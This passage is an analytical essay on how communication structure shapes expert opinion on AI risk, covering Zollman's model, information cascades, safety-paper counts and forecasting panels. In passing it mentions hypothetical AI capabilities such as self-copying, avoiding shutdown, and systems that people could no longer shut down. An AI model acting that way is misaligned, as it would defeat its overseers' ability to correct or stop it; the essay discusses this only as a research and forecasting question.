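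A specialist who knows a term may still be unable to answer a conditional question, and Field did not test that ability. A group could test it by asking each specialist for three numbers: the probability of B if A is true, its probability if A is false, and its overall probability. If the alignment researcher answers 0.6, 0.1 and 0.35, she must be giving A a probability of 0.5, and the group can ask her whether she meant to. If she answers 0.6, 0.1 and 0.7, no probability for A is consistent with her answers, and she has misunderstood at least one of the questions.

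## When close communication makes opinion on AI risk settle too early

Specialists who work on different questions about AI risk still read one another's papers, attend the same conferences and hear one another's estimates. In Zollman's 2007 model, a community that communicates this closely can drop a good option after a few unlucky results. In later simulations, this problem was serious only if the community was small, each round brought little data and the options were nearly equal in merit. It also arises only if evidence about an option stops arriving when nobody is working on it.

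Some AI risk researchers develop methods for making AI systems safe, while others estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Zollman's conditions fit the first kind of work better than the second.

### Checking the conditions

Researchers learn whether a safety method works by building and testing it. If everyone drops the method, no new results come in, as happened with the new treatment in Zollman's model. Forecasters, by contrast, get news about AI whatever they believe. Zollman notes that passive observers would have avoided this problem.

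*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) contains an example. On April 20, 2026, the institute began asking a panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median answers were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On May 8, the evaluation organization METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A forecaster who had expected slow progress could see this result as easily as anyone else.

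Some evidence about risk depends on what people choose to study. In 2023 the institute asked people who disagreed about AI risk which near-term events would change their minds most. One of the strongest candidates was a finding by METR or a similar group that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The worried participants would become less worried if several years passed without such a finding. But the lack of a finding is reassuring only if somebody has run the tests. If everyone who could pay for the tests had already decided that the danger was remote, nobody would run them, and the lack of findings would seem to confirm their opinion.

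The condition about small numbers is harder to judge. By a rough estimate, about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. In Zollman's model, a fully connected community of 600 with random starting opinions would wrongly abandon the better method less than 0.2 percent of the time. But if all 600 had taken their starting opinions from six prominent colleagues, the risk would be about 20 percent, the same as for a community of six.

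Chance errors are probably a smaller problem in this field than in medicine, because researchers can often test a model thousands of times. A bigger worry is that today's systems may not behave like the more capable ones that cause concern. As with Eddy Palmer's faulty stain, repeating the same tests would not remove this kind of error, but wide communication might help expose it.

Nobody knows how close the rival methods are in merit, and many have different purposes. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, while control research looks for ways to limit the damage a model could do even if it had bad goals. Two versions of one training technique might be nearly equal, but then choosing the worse one would do little harm. The Zollman effect therefore seems most likely for a method that few people work on, whose first results are ambiguous, in a group whose members take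 their opinions from the same few colleagues.

### How concentrated safety research is

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences, accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to mid-2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers, based on their titles and abstracts. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026.

| Area | Safety papers | Share |
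|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (studying a model's internal workings) | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training (training models to behave as intended) | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause errors) | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (searching for ways to make a model misbehave) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards (measures that block harmful use) | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 164 | 7% |
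| Eleven other areas | 267 | 11% |

Two of these papers picked at random have a 16 percent chance of belonging to the same area, so the field has not converged on one approach. Adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Yet some approaches have few papers, including control, with nine. These counts leave out workshop papers, company reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears, so the small areas may be larger than they look.

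Money is more concentrated, at least among philanthropic funders. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, is credited in 120 of the papers, and the next funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10. But only about 600 of the papers have a traceable connection to any safety organization or funder. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had one, and in 2026, 150 of 954 did. Most of the newcomers therefore come from outside the established safety community, which makes it less likely that they all start with the same opinions. The acknowledgments do not show how much money went to each approach.

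The community is also far from a complete network. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), research on alignment has split into two largely parallel tracks. Safety researchers concentrate on highly capable systems, deception and existential risk, while ethics researchers concentrate on present harms, social bias and flaws in how companies build AI. The split can preserve variety, but a result from one track may never reach researchers on the other whose minds it would change.

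We can't tell from these counts whether nine papers on control is too few, because Kitcher's planner would also need each approach's return function, which gives its chance of success for any number of researchers. Suppose 600 researchers can choose between two rival approaches whose chances of success are at most 0.6 and 0.3. In Kitcher's formula, the best split depends on k, which measures how quickly an approach benefits from more researchers.

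| Workers an approach needs to reach half its maximum | k | Best split of 600 people |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.1 | 303 and 297 |
| 69 | 0.01 | 335 and 265 |
| 693 | 0.001 | 600 and 0 |

The best plan may be to split work almost evenly between the same two approaches or to put all of it into one, depending on a number that nobody has measured. The planner would also have to know whether the approaches are rivals. Kitcher's formula assumes that only one can succeed, but a company might use interpretability, control and safeguards together, with each catching failures that the others miss. In that case, extra work on two of them may not make up for neglecting the third.

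### Sharing results and sharing verdicts

The scientists in Zollman's models share their experimental results, but people discussing AI risk often share only their conclusions, such as "I think the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent." A community can settle on an opinion too early by copying conclusions, even if every member reasons perfectly.

Abhijit Banerjee described this process in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, who called it an information cascade. Zollman explains it with an example in which people draw marbles from a bag and announce in turn which color they think is more common. In a simpler version, the bag is equally likely to contain 70 percent red marbles or 70 percent blue ones. Each person privately draws one marble, puts it back and announces her guess. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she guesses the color she drew.

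Suppose the first two people announce red. The third knows that both drew red, so she announces red even if her own marble is blue, because two reds outweigh one blue. The fourth knows that she would have said red either way, so he learns nothing from her. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. If the first two people disagree, their announcements cancel out and the third relies on her own marble, as the first did.

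The chance that two people in a row both draw the right color is 0.49, and the chance that both draw the wrong one is 0.09. The group therefore ends up wrong about 16 percent of the time, no matter how many people join. If instead 50 people showed one another their marbles, the majority color would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to experts. Suppose ten experts, each right 70 percent of the time, all give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, and a listener initially considered both answers equally likely. If the experts reached their answers independently, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. If they announced their answers in turn, as with the marbles, only the first two announcements carry information and the odds are 5.4 to 1. If nine of them copied the first, the odds are 2.3 to 1.

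Zollman reports that laboratory groups largely behave as the theory predicts and fail to make full use of what their members know. Some people depart from the theory by following their own marble when they should follow the crowd, which gives those after them new information. Others depart from it by not realizing that announcements late in a cascade add little information. But the theory also implies that the group eventually reaches the right answer if some people may receive evidence strong enough to outweigh any number of earlier announcements. For AI risk, a clear demonstration of a dangerous capability might have that effect.

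Sharing verdicts can help. In the phlogiston simulation by Hallgren and colleagues, it corrected a group whose own measurements could hardly distinguish the theories. But the group with better data had formed its opinion from its own measurements. A verdict is useful to others when it is based on new evidence, and a probability alone does not show whether it is.

The history of AI safety funding shows why this matters. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* describes how Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority after a "shallow investigation" of informal discussions with researchers and investors who had already publicly raised the alarm. Holden Karnofsky, one of the foundation's leaders, wrote that no established field had the relevant expertise. He said he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the issues than the philosopher Nick Bostrom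 or relevant staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small research organization.

This was not a pure cascade, since anyone could examine the arguments in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. But people who have publicly raised an alarm are not a random sample of informed opinion. A researcher who later took the foundation's grants as separate evidence that experts were worried would also be counting some of the same people twice.

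### Experiments with estimates

Many questions about AI risk call for a number rather than a yes or no. Jan Lorenz and colleagues reported in 2011 that people who could see one another's answers to factual questions gave increasingly similar estimates and became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found in 2017 that the outcome depends on who is connected to whom. When everyone had the same number of connections, discussion improved the group's average estimate. According to Zollman, when one person was connected to everyone else, the group moved toward that person's initial guess.

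Repeated averaging can explain this. Suppose five people estimate the probability of some event, and one says 20 percent while the other four say 1 percent. In every round, each person replaces her estimate with the average of her own and those she can see. If everybody sees everybody, they agree on 4.8 percent. If the four see only the person who said 20 percent, and she sees all of them, they end up at 8.3 percent, because her opinion reaches each of the others directly and then comes back to her through them.

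A well-connected person does no harm if she is also the best informed. Zollman points out that in models of this kind, the most reliable networks give the most connections to the most reliable people. Forecasters can sometimes meet this condition by checking records of past accuracy, but it is hard to meet for AI catastrophe because nobody has a record of forecasting such events.

### Whether discussion has brought forecasters together

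The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a good test of whether close discussion quickly produces agreement about AI risk. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were skeptical of the danger and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people who had excelled in forecasting tournaments, and all the concerned participants were specialists. They read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

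The median skeptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10 percent at the start to 0.12 percent at the end, and the median concerned participant's went from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining disagreement, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The groups also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring their views closer together, but the answer to one of the best they found was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

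This is evidence that people who discuss AI risk don't simply drift into agreement, but it is weaker evidence that their opinions are independent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and members of the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned participants. These 11 people may have influenced one another, or read the same few authors, years before the project began. Two camps in a community can fail to persuade each other even when the members of each camp agree too easily among themselves.

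For both groups, whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk was a highly informative question, which suggests that people watch the opinions of their own side. That can be sensible, because well-informed colleagues who change their minds have probably learned something. But if everyone waits for others to change their minds first, a group may keep its view after the evidence has changed, or shift a long way because of one person's mistake.

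The two camps agreed more about the distant future. The median concerned participant gave a 40 percent chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years, and the median skeptic gave 30 percent. Much of their disagreement was about timing. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the skeptics gave 2450.

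More recent answers from a larger panel show superforecasters and experts close together on several questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how important AI would be by 2040. On its scale, level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

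Experts and superforecasters also gave the same median probability, 80 percent, that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The groups may have moved closer because they saw the same advances in AI, or because they read one another's forecasts, which the institute publishes. The averages cannot separate these explanations. This round did not repeat the 2023 question about existential catastrophe, so it does not show whether that gap has narrowed.

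The question about general intelligence also shows how verdicts and facts can get mixed up, because it asks panelists what their fellow panelists will say. A panelist who gives an event a 30 percent probability writes down the same number as one who expects 30 percent of the panel to say it has happened, but they are making different claims. Readers objected to how the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier announcement of the panel, presented the answers to a question of this type, and the institute revised its report.

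### What reaches the public

Most of the people who decide how to respond to AI risk are not specialists, so it matters how a scientific community's structure affects opinion outside it. Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers added a public to Zollman's model in *How the structure of scientific communities could affect the public uptake of uncertain science* (2025). In their main comparison, 20 scientists choose between an established theory and a new one that is in fact better. Twenty citizens, who start out favoring the old theory and do not influence one another, also see all the scientists' results.

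When everybody trusted every result, more tightly clustered networks led more scientists to the better theory but made it less likely that every citizen would accept it. In the extreme case, with no links among the scientists, fewer than half of them ended up favoring the better theory, yet all the citizens did.

A calculation with the formula from Zollman's model explains this odd result. About ten of the 20 scientists start out favoring the new theory. If they work in isolation, each has, on average, about a 39 percent chance of giving up on it after bad luck. The chance that all ten give up is less than one in 10,000, so somebody almost always keeps testing and the citizens keep receiving evidence. If the scientists share everything, they either all carry on or all stop, and the chance that they stop is about 5 percent.

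Ferrari and colleagues then added affinity bias, the tendency to trust people with similar beliefs. An agent's trust in a reported result falls by twice the difference between her probability for the new theory and the reporting scientist's, and reaches zero when they are 0.5 apart. With this bias, no network ended with all its scientists persuaded, and few ended with even half the citizens persuaded. Moderately clustered networks did best on average, because scientists with few links heard too little and those with many links spread misleading results quickly.

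The way the model represents distrust may exaggerate the harm. A citizen who distrusts a scientist concludes that the reported result probably did not occur, which counts against the theory it supported. Suppose a citizen gives the new theory a probability of 0.30, and a scientist who gives it 0.70 reports one success, with tests that are right 60 percent of the time. The citizen's probability falls to 0.26, whereas it would stay at 0.30 if she ignored the report. The effect is weaker with the batches of five or ten trials that the simulations used. Ferrari and colleagues also report that another formula for the bias led to the same qualitative conclusions.

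The citizens in this model see every experiment, whereas people who follow the debate about AI mostly hear conclusions. Ferrari and colleagues cite research in which a perceived lack of consensus among scientists slightly lowered people's belief in reported findings. A divided community might therefore produce better evidence about AI risk but find it harder to persuade the public. If experts hid their disagreement to avoid this, the public would hear matching answers that may rest on very few independent judgments.

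### If time is short

Scientists in a sparse network take longer to agree, which matters if powerful AI systems may arrive soon. If each round took a month, the complete network of 100 scientists that Rosenstock and colleagues simulated would settle on the better of two nearly equal methods in less than two years, while the cycle would take about 165 years. The practical difference would be smaller, because many scientists would be using the better method long before everyone was almost certain of it.

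The choice between speed and reliability can still be close. Suppose a connected community picks the better safety method 80 percent of the time and always finishes before a company has to decide. A sparse community picks it 90 percent of the time but may finish too late for its answer to be useful. The sparse community is the better choice only if its chance of finishing in time is above 89 percent.

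However, a late answer still has value if the company can change its method afterward. The case for taking longer is strongest for decisions that nobody can reverse, such as releasing a system that people could no longer shut down. But companies can wait on those decisions only if their competitors wait too. For everyday safety work, sharing results quickly makes more sense. A laboratory that learns of a failed safeguard should tell others at once, since they may be relying on it.

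### Remedies that keep the evidence flowing

The simplest remedy is for experts to write down their estimates before they hear anyone else's. This takes little time and removes the part of a cascade that comes from speaking in turn. The experts' evidence still won't be independent if they have read the same papers, belong to the same cluster in Field's survey or consulted the same AI system. A group could at least detect this problem by asking each expert to list what most influenced their estimate.

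Reserving money for minority approaches addresses the other danger, that the field stops gathering evidence about a safety method it has abandoned. The reserve can be small, but somebody has to decide which approaches to fund. If the choice falls to the people whose judgment the reserve is meant to balance, they may protect only the minority views they already respect. A grant lottery would reduce their influence.

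Money for forecasting would do more good if it paid for tests that could change minds in both groups. In the 2023 project, the concerned participants' most informative questions tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while the skeptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that investigating one group's uncertainties would often fail to persuade the other, so a funder who paid only for the tests one group wanted might leave the other group's opinion unchanged.

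Experts can also give the reasons for their judgments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that panelists wrote over 460,000 words explaining their forecasts in the first three surveys and spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. A reader can check whether ten similar forecasts rest on ten arguments or one. Readers can also use the reasons to find the source of a disagreement. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about discussions of AI risk on a popular podcast, sorts the opposing arguments into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. This sorting is useful because new data could settle a factual dispute but not a moral one.

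*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes a shorter version for policymakers, in which they ask how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it will not. The brief turns the answers into two figures. Belief is the strength of the evidence for the risk, and Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

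Suppose two experts both put the chance of a catastrophe at 20 percent. One has strong evidence on both sides, 0.2 for and 0.8 against, so her Belief and Plausibility are both 0.2. The other has hardly any evidence, 0.05 for and 0.10 against, so his figures are 0.05 and 0.90. Someone who heard only the two 20 percent estimates would think the second expert had confirmed the first.

The 2023 participants understood one another's arguments and still disagreed, so stating reasons will not necessarily lead people to agree. People can also copy an argument as easily as a number, but a copied argument is easier to recognize. If somebody later finds a mistake in it, everyone who relied on it can learn that they need to reconsider.
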